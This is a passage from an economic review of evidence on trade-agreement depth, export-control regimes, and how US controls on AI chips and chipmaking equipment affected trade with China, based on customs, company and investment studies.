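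Mattoo and colleagues ran a similar check and found, more reassuringly, no statistical relationship between a pair of countries' current trade and the depth of their agreements in future years. The two studies cover different periods and use different estimators, so one doesn't refute the other. Their study has a different weakness. Because it uses pair effects, its estimate depends on pairs whose depth changed between 2002 and 2014, and many of the largest changes came from the EU's enlargements in 2004 and 2007. New members also got subsidies from the EU budget, gradual access to its labour market and a court that could rule against their governments. An estimate that depends heavily on those countries counts the effects of all of this as effects of the number of provisions.

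Trade agreements with a chapter on investment usually also have chapters on services and intellectual property, and a regression can't separate the effects of chapters that nearly always appear together. Kohl and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to estimate the separate effects of 26 provisions and institutional features. They combined the correlated ones into a smaller number of uncorrelated factors, in three different ways, and then tested which factors were associated with more trade. The sign for environmental provisions was positive in one grouping, undetermined in another and negative in the third.

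Holger Breinlich and co-authors took a different approach in *Machine Learning in International Trade Research*. They used the lasso, a method that drops explanatory variables which contribute little. In a gravity model it chooses the coefficients βₖ that minimise

(lack of fit) + λ·Σₖ|βₖ|

The second term is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. As λ rises, more of them become exactly zero, and the provisions that remain are the best predictors of trade. If two provisions usually appear together, though, the lasso may keep one and drop the other largely by chance. Breinlich and co-authors therefore added a second step, searching for other provisions that predict the presence of those the lasso had kept. This step returns a wider group of candidates, any of which might be responsible for the trade effects, because the treaty texts vary little independently of one another. The provisions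 they associate with larger trade effects concern technical barriers to trade, antidumping duties, trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures), subsidies and competition policy.

### Whether enforcement itself raises trade

Kohl and colleagues came closest to testing enforcement, because they estimated the same model twice, once with every provision that an agreement covers and once with only the enforceable ones. Their index for an agreement is

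I = (W/13 + X/4 + Q/9) / 3

W is the number of provisions in the 13 areas that the WTO also regulates. X is the number in four areas outside its remit (capital mobility, competition, environment and labour). Q counts nine institutional features, such as dispute settlement, consultation and transparency. The index runs from 0 to 1.

They estimated the model on trade between 181 countries from 1948 to 2007. The Poisson version gives a coefficient of 0.539 for the index of covered provisions and 0.575 for the index of enforceable ones. The coefficient also rises in their main regressions when they count only enforceable provisions, which they take as evidence that depth matters. But the average agreement scores 0.621 on the first index and only 0.577 on the second, because fewer provisions pass the stricter test. At these average scores, the predicted gain in trade is about 40% with the first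 index and 39% with the second, so the larger coefficient mostly reflects the lower scores on the second index.

The close result is unsurprising because the two indices have a correlation of 0.96. Agreements that cover a lot also tend to contain many enforceable provisions, so few cases could show what enforceability adds. The estimates for dispute settlement are no clearer: the sign was positive in one of the three groupings, undetermined in the other two, and negative when Kohl and colleagues entered every provision separately. Their model also has no pair effects, and its simplest version puts the gain from an average agreement at about 80%.

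Kohl and colleagues also conclude that provisions outside the WTO's mandate reduce trade. The coefficient for those provisions is large and negative in their regressions in logarithms, but in the Poisson version it is −0.169 with a standard error of 0.121, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The coefficient on institutional features is positive in both versions, but that category ranges from dispute settlement to a simple list of objectives.

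The other two studies don't compare enforceable with unenforceable commitments. Dür and colleagues don't include enforcement in their depth measures, and Mattoo and colleagues count only enforceable provisions in the measure behind their main results. A better test would compare agreements that have a binding obligation in one area with agreements that cover the same area without one. Services would suit this test if the two groups of signatories were otherwise similar, since the data of Kohl and colleagues include 86 agreements with binding obligations on services and 82 without.

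Even that test would concern only the wording of treaties, and a chip agreement also depends on whether somebody notices a breach. Under an ordinary trade agreement, an exporter who pays a tariff that the other country promised to abolish has every reason to complain to its own government. When a buyer passes restricted chips on to a forbidden customer, both of them gain, and the government that wrote the condition has to discover the transfer itself. The same enforceable clause may therefore achieve less in an access agreement than in a trade treaty.

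### Export-control regimes as agreements

Governments also sign agreements to restrict trade. When only one country controls an export, buyers may switch to suppliers elsewhere, so countries with similar technology have tried to coordinate their controls.

During the Cold War, members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and other aligned states used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate what they would refuse to sell to the Soviet Union and its close allies. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes CoCom as an exclusive, informal body that did most of its work out of public view. CoCom ended in 1994.

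The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from the 1970s, coordinates controls on nuclear goods. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1978 and China in 2004, so its membership has long extended beyond the West. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A third regime covers missiles, and a fourth covers chemical and biological weapons.

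Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom was. Its founding document states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". In WorldECR (2022), a journal on export controls, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein write that all four current regimes change their lists only by consensus. Russia belongs to three of them, so it can veto new entries and even its own removal. Wolf and Weinstein also say that most American allies had laws that let them control little beyond what was on the regimes' lists, which left the United States to act alone on many of its concerns about China.

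Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, estimated how these regimes affect trade between their members. They fitted a gravity model to trade between pairs of countries from 1965 to 2010 and compared pairs that belonged to the same regime with pairs that did not. Members of the same regime traded considerably more with each other. The increase was about as large as the increase economists find for preferential trade agreements, and it varied by regime.

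Fan and colleagues argue that agreements to restrict exports go with more trade because they coordinate regulation. If two governments control the same goods and trust each other to stop re-exports, each can let its companies sell to the other with fewer licences and delays. Wolf and Weinstein propose offering this easier trade to attract countries to a new regime, whose members would remove most export-control limits on trade with one another.

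Alliances are a competing explanation, because military allies may trade more for reasons unrelated to export licences. Fan, Handley and Limão's *Supplemental Appendix, "Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports"* lists the dates on which countries joined each regime and NATO. Of the 17 CoCom members, all but Japan and Australia were also in NATO, so it is hard to tell the two effects apart.

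The dates when countries joined also make it hard to isolate the effect of each agreement. Only Spain (1985) and Australia (1989) joined CoCom during the years that the study covers, so researchers could compare trade before and after joining for only two countries. In contrast, 33 countries joined Wassenaar at once in 1996, a year after the WTO began work and Austria, Finland and Sweden entered the EU, and when much of central Europe was already signing trade agreements with its western neighbours. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has more variation, because its members joined throughout the period and came from both sides of the Cold War.

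Even if the regimes caused the whole estimated increase, that increase is only in trade between members, so it doesn't show whether the Soviet Union or any other target went without the listed goods. Two members could trade 30% more with each other after joining whether they stopped selling listed goods to the target or kept selling as much as before. The study also covers total exports, of which controlled goods are a small part, so a complete embargo on a few advanced machines could leave the totals almost unchanged.

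Fewer studies examine the countries that export controls target. In *Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls*, Sundaram and Richardson (2013) estimated how much high-technology trade to expect between ten exporting countries and their customers, then compared the estimates with actual sales. Importers considered security threats bought only about half the expected amount from the ten. But some exporters comparable to the United States sold more than expected to these importers, and Sundaram and Richardson take this as a sign that those exporters enforced the shared controls less strictly. Political hostility and the importers' own trade barriers could account for some of the overall shortfall. The measure also leaves out anything the importers bought from other countries or made at home.

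## What trade statistics show about the chip controls

Customs offices record the value, destination and type of goods for nearly every shipment that crosses a border. Gravity studies of trade agreements rely on these records, and a few economists have now used them in the same way to study the American controls on China. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, followed trade up to September 2023, and Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, followed it up to August 2024. Both found that American chip exports to China fell, but their estimates for chipmaking machines point in opposite directions.

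Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes mean the same thing in almost every country. No code covers only AI chips. A bare processor goes under 854231, together with processors for laptops, cars and washing machines. A processor mounted on a board usually goes under 847330, the code for computer parts and accessories, and a finished server goes under the heading for computers. H100s can therefore appear in three categories of the trade statistics, all of which also include unrestricted goods.

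### Chip exports to China

Hayakawa used data on monthly exports of 672 kinds of machinery and electronics from 36 countries to 190 destinations, starting in January 2018. Including zero flows would have produced more than 300 million rows, too many for the available computers, so Hayakawa fitted the gravity equation to the logarithms of about 27 million positive flows. Hayakawa counted Hong Kong as part of China because more than 90% of the American goods it re-exports go to the mainland.

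The equation has a fixed effect for each combination of importer, product and month. This absorbs China's total demand for processors in March 2023, for example. The estimate therefore measures whether American firms' processor sales to China did better or worse than those of other countries, allowing for how each supplier did in other markets.

On this measure, American processor exports to China fell by 64% in value and 56% in number after October 2022. AI chips cannot account for most of the fall in number, because they make up a tiny share of the units under a trade code that also covers the controllers in household appliances. American firms were also selling China far more processors in 2019 and 2020 than just before the rule, so part of the decline may already have been under way.

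South Korea mainly sells China memory chips. Hayakawa found that these exports fell 39% after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in August 2020 to chips made abroad for Huawei, and a further 31% after October 2022. The second fall came from lower average prices, which suggests that Korean firms were sending fewer of their most advanced chips. Kim and Cho's *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (2024) also found that exports declined after October 2022, that memory was among the hardest-hit products, and that prices per unit fell.

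Taiwan's main chip exports to China, which fall under a code for miscellaneous integrated circuits, did not change significantly after either rule. Hayakawa found that its exports to China under code 847330, which includes Nvidia's boards, rose by about 26% in value and 40% in quantity after August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that its best chips needed a licence. Hayakawa attributes the rise to Nvidia replacing the A100 and H100 with the A800 and H800, which had slower chip-to-chip links and were still legal to sell.

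Of the estimates in the two studies, this one comes closest to measuring trade in AI chips, and it shows a rise. The evidence is weak because the increase in value is significant only at the 10% level and the code also covers ordinary computer parts. The data also end in September 2023, a month before BIS banned the A800 and H800.

Bonnet and colleagues tracked exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore from January 2017 under 32 six-digit codes: 13 for chips and related parts, 17 for manufacturing equipment and 2 for wafers, the discs on which factories make chips. The codes don't include 847330 or the heading for computers, so their results for chips leave out most finished AI hardware.

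The study covers four rounds of American rules, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It leaves out additions to the Entity List, which affect only named companies. It uses a triple difference, which compares the change in exports of controlled products to China with the change in exports of the same products to other destinations and of uncontrolled products to China.

On this measure, American chip exports to China fell by 21.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 39% to no change. A regression in logarithms gave a fall of 36%. Bonnet and colleagues note that chip exports to China from both the United States and the EU began to decline in the second half of 2021, about a year before the main controls. Exports to the rest of the world held steady, so something specific to China was already reducing sales.

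Other countries' chip exports to China didn't change on average, but they were about 16% higher in the month a rule took effect and 36% lower ten months later. Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan's exports fell by 26% over the whole period, whereas Hayakawa found no significant change. The difference probably comes from China's total chip imports, which dropped sharply in the second half of 2022 and stayed low. Hayakawa's importer-product-month effects remove a fall in China's demand for a given chip. Bonnet and colleagues cannot remove it, so it is included in their estimated effect of the controls.

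Bonnet and colleagues then convert their estimates into export-tax equivalents, the tax on exports that would have changed trade by the same amount. They use

τ = −(ΔX/X) / ε

where ΔX/X is the proportional change in exports and ε is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which exports fall when their cost rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 5, a typical value for manufactured goods, the 21.6% fall corresponds to a tax of 4.3%. An elasticity of 3 gives 7.2%, and an elasticity of 7 gives 3.1%. These taxes look mild because the formula spreads a ban on a few products over a whole category of chips. A Chinese company that could not get an H100 licence faced something closer to an infinite tax, while a buyer of ordinary microcontrollers faced none.

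### Chipmaking equipment

If China cannot buy AI chips, it can try to make them, but it depends on foreign machines to do so. The October 2022 rules therefore also restricted American exports of equipment for advanced chip factories. The most important machines are extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has not allowed their export to China since 2019. Chinese factories could still buy ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type.

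The United States asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to add export controls, and both announced them in March 2023. Japan's took effect on 23 July and cover 22 kinds of manufacturing equipment, mostly for depositing, etching, cleaning and printing layers on wafers, and one kind of inspection equipment. Japanese exporters now need a separate licence for each sale to about 160 countries, including China, while 42 others remain under general licences. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and extended to some deep-ultraviolet machines, though ASML could keep shipping these to China until the end of 2023.

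The table shows how exports of equipment to China changed after the American controls. Hayakawa's estimates start in October 2022, and the second column separates out the months from April 2023 onwards, when buyers knew that the Dutch and Japanese rules were coming.

| Exporter | Hayakawa, main estimate | Hayakawa, months from April 2023 separated | Bonnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −64% | −64% | +19% (not significant) |
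| Netherlands (EU in the last column) | −29% (not significant) | −61% | +139% |
| Japan | +5% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) | +65% |

Bonnet and colleagues estimate that combined exports from all countries other than the United States rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion more than in an average year before the controls. Singapore's exports rose by 94%, and Taiwan's fell by 38%. They treat the overall rise as equivalent to a 13.2% export subsidy, but their formula is an approximation for small changes. If exports respond to costs as in the gravity equation, with an elasticity of 5, a cost reduction of only 9.7% would produce a 66.2% rise.

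### Why the equipment estimates disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American firms sell China $100 million of equipment a month both before and after the rule, while other countries' sales to China rise from $200 million to $400 million and sales in other markets stay the same. Hayakawa's method compares suppliers within the Chinese market, so it would correctly show a 50% fall for American firms relative to other suppliers. Bonnet and colleagues compare China with other destinations, so their method would, also correctly, show no change for American firms and a 100% rise for everyone else.

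American equipment exports to China fell slightly after October 2022 and recovered a little from the second half of 2023. European, Japanese and Singaporean exports to China surged, so American firms lost market share even though their sales fell little.

Bonnet and colleagues' comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from growth in China's demand. The Chinese government was funding new chip factories throughout this period, partly through a national fund that began a second phase of about $28 billion in 2019. If those factories needed the kinds of machine that the United States had restricted, exports to China would have grown even without the controls. Bonnet and colleagues could not add a fixed effect for China's demand for each product, because it would also have absorbed the effect they wanted to measure. When they added one for broader groups of products, the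 estimated rise in other countries' exports fell from 66% to 37%. The smaller estimate is safer, but it may still include some growth in China's demand.

The choice of estimator also affects the size of the results, because Poisson regression gives large flows more weight than a regression in logarithms does. When Bonnet and colleagues used logarithms, their estimate of 66% dropped to 23%. For American equipment, they estimated a rise of 19% with Poisson regression and 10% with logarithms, neither statistically significant.

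The estimated 64% fall for American equipment looks too large. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi compared suppliers within the Chinese market, using Poisson regression on Chinese import records from 2021 to 2023. They estimated that China's imports of American equipment fell by about 27%, which is not statistically significant. When they allowed each product from each country its own trend, the estimate became a 43% rise. Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024) did find a significant fall in American equipment exports after October 2022, but their approach is similar to Hayakawa's, so their result is not independent support.

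For Dutch and Japanese equipment, the months each study covers matter more. Bonnet and colleagues traced other countries' equipment exports to China month by month after October 2022. Exports were 9% to 19% lower in the first three months, though only the third month's fall was statistically significant, and then stayed close to their old level until the seventh month. They were 95% higher in the eighth month, June 2023, and 156% higher in the tenth. Hayakawa's data end in September 2023 and the Dutch figures in August, so both capture only the start of the surge.

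June 2023 also falls between the announcement of the Dutch and Japanese controls and the dates they took effect. Chinese buyers had a reason to order early, and Hayakawa's estimates suggest that they probably did. From April 2023, Dutch equipment exports to China were almost four times their level in the previous six months, and Japanese exports were about 80% higher. Hayakawa's two Dutch effects combined put exports from April 2023 about 49% above their level before October 2022. Hayakawa's conclusion that Dutch exports fell therefore applies only to the first six months. For the months after that, Hayakawa's estimates, like those of Bonnet and colleagues, show an increase.

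Exports to China did not drop when the new controls took effect. Hayakawa and colleagues found that, relative to exports to the 42 countries that kept general licences, Japan's equipment exports to China were 21% higher between the rule's announcement and its start, and 75% higher afterwards. Sales to those 42 countries were falling, mainly because Taiwan was buying less, so the comparison exaggerates the rise. China's imports of one class of Dutch lithography machines rose to about six times the expected level after the Dutch rule began, which they attribute to ASML's permission to keep shipping until December.

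If a rush to buy brought purchases forward, later imports should fall below normal. China's total equipment imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023 and their growth eased during 2024, which fits that explanation. But the data end in August 2024, too early to show how much of the surge consisted of purchases moved up from later years. Bonnet and colleagues estimate separate effects of 28% for the October 2022 rules and 74% for those of November 2023. They acknowledge that fear of Dutch and Japanese controls probably raised the 74% figure. Their method cannot show whether a Dutch supplier took an order from an American one or received early an order it would have gotten in 2025 anyway.

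*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2024), from the South Korean research institute KIEP, reports a 32.5% decline in China's equipment imports. The decline was strongest in regions with advanced factories and foreign-owned plants, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Imports from the Netherlands rose. These findings would be compatible with a national surge in imports if the controls held back the most advanced plants while factories making older chips bought more.

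Chinese customs data, which divide this equipment into ten codes, support that reading to some extent. After Japan's rule took effect, China's imports of Japanese physical vapour deposition machines, which coat wafers with thin films, fell by about 65%. Imports of one type of Japanese lithography machine rose to about five times the expected level. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these lithography machines were older models outside the controls, which Chinese firms may use to make power chips for electric cars. China probably gained much more capacity for power chips than for AI chips.

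### What customs records cannot separate

Even the most detailed trade codes are far too broad to isolate controlled goods. In *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024) tried to match every item on the American control list to the ten-digit US export codes. They matched items by hand, used a table from the German export-control office, and ran software that scores how similar two descriptions are in meaning. Their broadest list covered 29% of all codes and about 40% of the value of American exports to China, but BIS licences covered only 0.72% of those exports in 2022, or $1.1 billion out of $153.8 billion.

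Using data from 2017 to 2021, Deseatnicov and colleagues found no fall in exports of controlled products to China. Chinese tariffs, however, reduced American exports by about 2.9% for each percentage point of tariff. The data end before the October 2022 rules, so they provide no evidence about the AI chip controls. But they show that even a large effect on the controlled items might not be visible in the totals.

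Hayakawa argues that broad codes make the estimated effects too small, never too large. That is true if trade in the uncontrolled goods under the same code does not change. Suppose a code covers $10 billion of trade and a rule bans $1 billion of it. If buyers respond by ordering 15% more of the other goods under the code, the total rises to $10.35 billion, and the ban appears to have increased trade.

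The only inspection equipment that Japan restricted was a tool for checking the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which China had little use for without the lithography machines. Japan's exports to China under the inspection code roughly doubled after the rule took effect, presumably because China was buying other inspection equipment. Effects are even harder to find in data for whole industries. In *Supply Chain Decoupling*, Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024) found no clear sign in such data that supply chains were separating, though some specific American controls did affect trade.

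Most of Nvidia's chips ship from Taiwan, so they don't appear in American exports to China. The 64% and 21.6% declines in American chip exports are therefore a poor measure of how many AI chips China lost. Taiwan's exports are a better measure, but chips can also reach China through third countries. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change in American exports of chips or equipment to Southeast Asia, while other countries' equipment exports to the region rose by 21% to 36%. Some of that equipment may have gone on to China, but new chip factories in Southeast Asia would also increase these exports. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires comparing exporters' and importers' records of the same trade, which researchers have attempted for Malaysia.

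The controls also target essentially one importer, China. A gravity study of trade agreements can average over dozens of agreements, so events in any one country matter less. With the chip controls, anything else that changed China's demand for particular chips or machines in the same months, such as a weak electronics market or a new subsidy, can be mistaken for an effect of the controls. The published margins of error are also probably too narrow. The usual formulas require many separate trade flows affected by the rule, but Hayakawa's estimate for American equipment is based on only one, US exports to China under a single product code.

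Export controls can also affect trade in goods they don't cover. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The ripple beyond borders*, identified 17 Japanese companies that were major suppliers to Huawei but didn't make the cutting-edge chips that the rule covered. Their exports to China fell in 2020 relative to those of similar firms, because Huawei had less use for their parts once it couldn't get the chips. If exports of uncontrolled goods also fall because of the controls, comparing them with exports of controlled goods understates the controls' effect.

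Buyers who act early cause another problem. Bonnet and colleagues checked whether exports of the restricted equipment were already rising before the rules and reported no significant difference in any month. But their table shows a significant difference eight months before the rules took effect, when exports were about 34% higher than in the last month before the rules. Chance could easily produce one such result among nine.

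But this check cannot detect stockpiling between rules. The United States first restricted these machines in October 2022 and tightened the rules in November 2023. If a Chinese factory placed an order in the summer of 2023 because it feared tighter rules, the order counts in the month-by-month estimates as an effect of the 2022 controls. Hayakawa's estimate for Nvidia's boards has the same problem, because Chinese companies may have bought some of the A800s and H800s that Taiwan shipped before October 2023 earlier than they otherwise would have.

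## What company records show: lost customers, new suppliers and new investment

Published customs figures can show that China bought fewer American chips or more Dutch machines, but they don't name the buyers or sellers. Some commercial databases list which companies supply which customers and when each relationship began and ended. Economists can use them to check whether a supplier that lost a Chinese customer found another one, and what the Chinese customer did next. Company accounts, patent files and investment records show how the companies themselves fared. The main studies of this kind cover blacklisted companies or older controls, and none isolates the effect of the controls on AI chips.

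### American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, identified 176 American suppliers that had a relationship with a Chinese customer close to the date when BIS put that customer on the Entity List, a list of military buyers, or the Unverified List of companies it could not check. They used FactSet Revere, a database that compiles supplier relationships from company filings, investor presentations and news reports.

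The comparison group is American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to a listed company. The paper tracks both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. Broad tariffs should affect both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a gap between them. The paper also compares listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones that had American suppliers. The table converts the paper's coefficients into percentages.

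| Outcome | Change after the listing |
|---|---|
| **American suppliers of listed companies** | |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
| New Chinese customers | −38% to −41% |
| All customers | −13% |
| American customers | −9% to −11% (not significant) |
| **Listed Chinese companies** | |
| Relationships ended with American suppliers | +70% to +76% |
| New Chinese suppliers | +49% to +60% |
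| All suppliers | no significant change |

Suppliers had to stop selling controlled goods to the listed company, but they also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings or that other customers would pass the goods on. They also report that the number of new Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%, but this looks like a conversion error, because their coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 correspond to the smaller falls in the table.

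The suppliers did not make up for these losses elsewhere. Their share of customers in Europe and in friendly Asian economies did not rise, their revenue fell by about 8%, and they cut their workforce by about 7%. Share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $130 billion in market value across 156 companies. That figure reflects investors' expectations, including any fear of tighter rules, so it does not measure lost sales.

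*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found a similar spillover after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. The paper reports that affected American companies also exported less of other products and less to other destinations.

### Replacing a supplier and replacing the supply

Listed Chinese companies ended up with about as many suppliers as before, but the Chinese share of those suppliers rose by about a third. Some foreign companies probably gained too. Suppliers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada that sold to listed companies had 14% to 17% more revenue than similar companies that also sold to China. These figures cover all their sales, so they don't show how much of the extra revenue came from the listed companies.

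The Chinese comparison is weaker than the American one. Crosignani and colleagues matched companies by their number of business relationships but not by industry, even though BIS mostly lists technology companies, which the Chinese government was already encouraging to buy at home. The data on listed companies also include only 211 yearly observations, equivalent to about 30 companies followed for seven years.

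Investors also expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that when BIS listed a Chinese company, its American suppliers' shares fell 2.93% and its Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48%. The Chinese suppliers later applied for more patents, and state-owned companies led the increase.

A count of suppliers does not measure how much they deliver. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company buys 100 advanced processors a month from an American firm, loses that firm, and finds a Chinese one that can deliver 30 slower ones. The database records one supplier lost and one gained, so the number of suppliers stays the same, while the computing power delivered each month falls by more than 70%.

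Company accounts give some idea of whether supplies fell. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined Chinese companies on the Entity List. The study was done for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Of 1,227 listed companies, 149 had enough financial data between 2012 and 2024. The study compared listed companies with unlisted Chinese companies from industries in which BIS had listed at least one firm, giving more weight to those that most resembled the listed companies beforehand.

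After listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets were 36% lower and employment was 33% lower. The revenue gap grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though only companies that BIS listed before 2020 have five years of data. Solvency and the value of buildings and machinery did not change significantly.

These effects are surprisingly large for a rule that restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the products got worse without American parts, that customers avoided a blacklisted company, or that the company could not make enough to fill its orders. Only the first and third explanations would mean that the controls cut off supplies.

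The data could bias the result in either direction. Albertson and colleagues required at least three years of accounts after the listing, which leaves out companies that closed soon afterwards and so understates the damage. They also could not see whether listed companies moved business into new, unlisted ones. Huawei's sale of Honor, for example, took revenue out of Huawei's accounts but left the phones on the market. Transfers like that would make the controls look more damaging than they were.

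Even if the true fall in revenue is half the estimate, listed companies probably did not fully replace what they had lost. The two studies cover different sets of companies, but together they suggest that listed companies found new suppliers more easily than they found equivalent goods.

### Research and patents

If controls push Chinese companies to develop substitutes, domestic production may replace some of the lost supply. The most detailed evidence comes from a much older rule. In 2007 BIS began requiring a licence for certain goods when the exporter knew they were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how Chinese importers responded.

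The draft rule covered 77 customs categories, and BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. The affected companies are those that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007. The comparison group had imported some of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59. This comparison is useful because officials had considered controlling both sets of goods, but they did not choose at random which to drop. BIS considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether other countries sold it. The goods that stayed on the list were therefore probably harder to replace.

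Compared with the other importers, affected companies cut their imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% and from the whole world by 55.4%. Few turned to other foreign suppliers, and the share of companies importing these goods from outside the United States fell slightly. Over the same period, which runs to 2013, their research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%.

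The percentages sound larger than the underlying changes. Before the rule, 12% of company-years included a patent application, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. The R&D result is also fragile, because the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues paired each affected company with a closely similar one. The increase in patents remained significant. To check whether the extra patents were copies of foreign technology, they counted only those that the Chinese patent office later granted, and these also rose.

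Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods responded in a more targeted way. Their patent applications in the controlled technologies more than quadrupled, from a very low base, while their other patents did not increase significantly. But the records that identify these suppliers start in 2014, seven years after the rule, so the sample leaves out companies that tried to make a controlled product and gave up before then, and favours those that succeeded.

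Studies of the Entity List disagree on whether blacklisted companies do more research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending. The journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), adds that companies under the strictest licensing terms received more government money, while other listed companies built up inventories. Stockpiled parts can hide a loss of supply for a year or two.

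Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, suggest a way to reconcile these findings. They found that American sanctions hurt the targeted companies and their customers, while companies further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original inventions. That fits the 2007 evidence on suppliers. A supplier gains a protected market when its foreign rivals leave, but the blacklisted buyer has to fund research from shrinking revenue.

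More patents do not necessarily mean more products. Affected importers' sales were 3.4% lower after the 2007 rule, and Liu and colleagues do not settle whether the extra research made companies more productive. The number of AI chips that Chinese factories make is a better measure of domestic substitution than the number of patents.

### Investment abroad

Chinese companies can also respond by building factories in other countries. Liu and Lu (2026), in *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI*, measured this using records of foreign direct investment (FDI, building or buying businesses abroad). For each industry, they identified the first year since 2008 in which any government placed an export restriction on China. They compared restricted industries with ones that no such restriction had hit.

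After the first restriction, the value of Chinese companies' investment rose by about 120% in the industries and countries where they already invested. This estimate is based on 229 combinations of country and industry. The chance that they would invest in any particular industry and country did not rise overall, but it rose by about three percentage points, from 4.9%, in what Liu and Lu call connector economies (Vietnam, Poland, Mexico, Morocco and Indonesia), and by a similar amount in Southeast Asia.

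Countries that received this investment also imported more from China, especially inputs used by many other industries. Liu and Lu found no matching rise in these countries' exports to the United States or the world, and conclude that Chinese companies were moving production, not just relabelling goods to avoid tariffs.

That test is less informative about export controls, because a company avoiding American tariffs sends goods through Vietnam to the United States, while one avoiding an export control sends them through Vietnam to China or uses them in Vietnam. Total exports include shipments to China, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase. The trade results also depend on only 26 comparison units.

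China's industrial policy could explain part of the rise in investment, since the government was promoting many of the industries that other countries restricted. Liu and Lu tried to remove this influence by comparing strategic industries only with one another, and the increase remained. But the strategic industries on their main list are all in mining, energy and manufacturing, so the results provide little evidence about Chinese companies that use chips in data centres abroad.

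### Whether the results apply to AI chips

Albertson and colleagues point out that their study covers restrictions on named companies, not on particular products such as AI chips. A blacklisted company may be able to evade restrictions by buying through an affiliate that is not blacklisted, whereas the chip rules apply to every buyer in China. The evidence about blacklisted companies therefore probably understates how hard it is to buy a controlled chip legally.

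AI chips are also much harder to replace than most of the goods in these studies. After the 2007 rule, affected companies cut their imports of controlled goods by more than half but lost only 3.4% of their sales, so most could evidently manage without the imports or find a Chinese substitute. A company that trains large AI models cannot halve its chip supply and carry on almost as before. It also cannot easily switch to a European or Japanese supplier, because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips and the foreign direct product rule covers them. The finding that suppliers in allied countries gained is therefore the least likely to apply to AI chips.

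The findings about American suppliers may not apply to Nvidia. Most suppliers struggled to find new customers, but Nvidia had other buyers waiting while chip packaging was scarce. Many suppliers also stopped selling to Chinese customers they could legally have kept, probably because they could not be sure who was behind an order. Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep selling to China.

The response of Chinese suppliers is the result most likely to hold for AI chips, because a ban on Nvidia's best products gives Chinese chip designers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. But their chips must also be manufactured, and the controls on chipmaking machines make that harder. The 2007 rule led to more patents within a few years, but that is weak evidence of how long it takes to build a competitive chip industry under those restrictions.

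## Counting where the chips went

Customs records mix AI chips with other goods, and company records name only some of the buyers, so other researchers have tried to count how many chips each country received. The broadest count is a database that Epoch AI released in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world.

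These shares show where chips are, not who uses them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share.

### From trade and sales records to national shares

Turning customs records into national shares takes several steps. An H100 may leave Taiwan on a board, go into a server in Mexico and then cross into the United States. Adding up every country's imports would count that chip twice, so an analyst has to subtract what each country sends on. The analyst also has to separate AI hardware from other goods under the same codes. Unit prices help, since an AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Finally, the analyst converts dollars into H100e and adds the chips a country makes for itself, which never cross a border.

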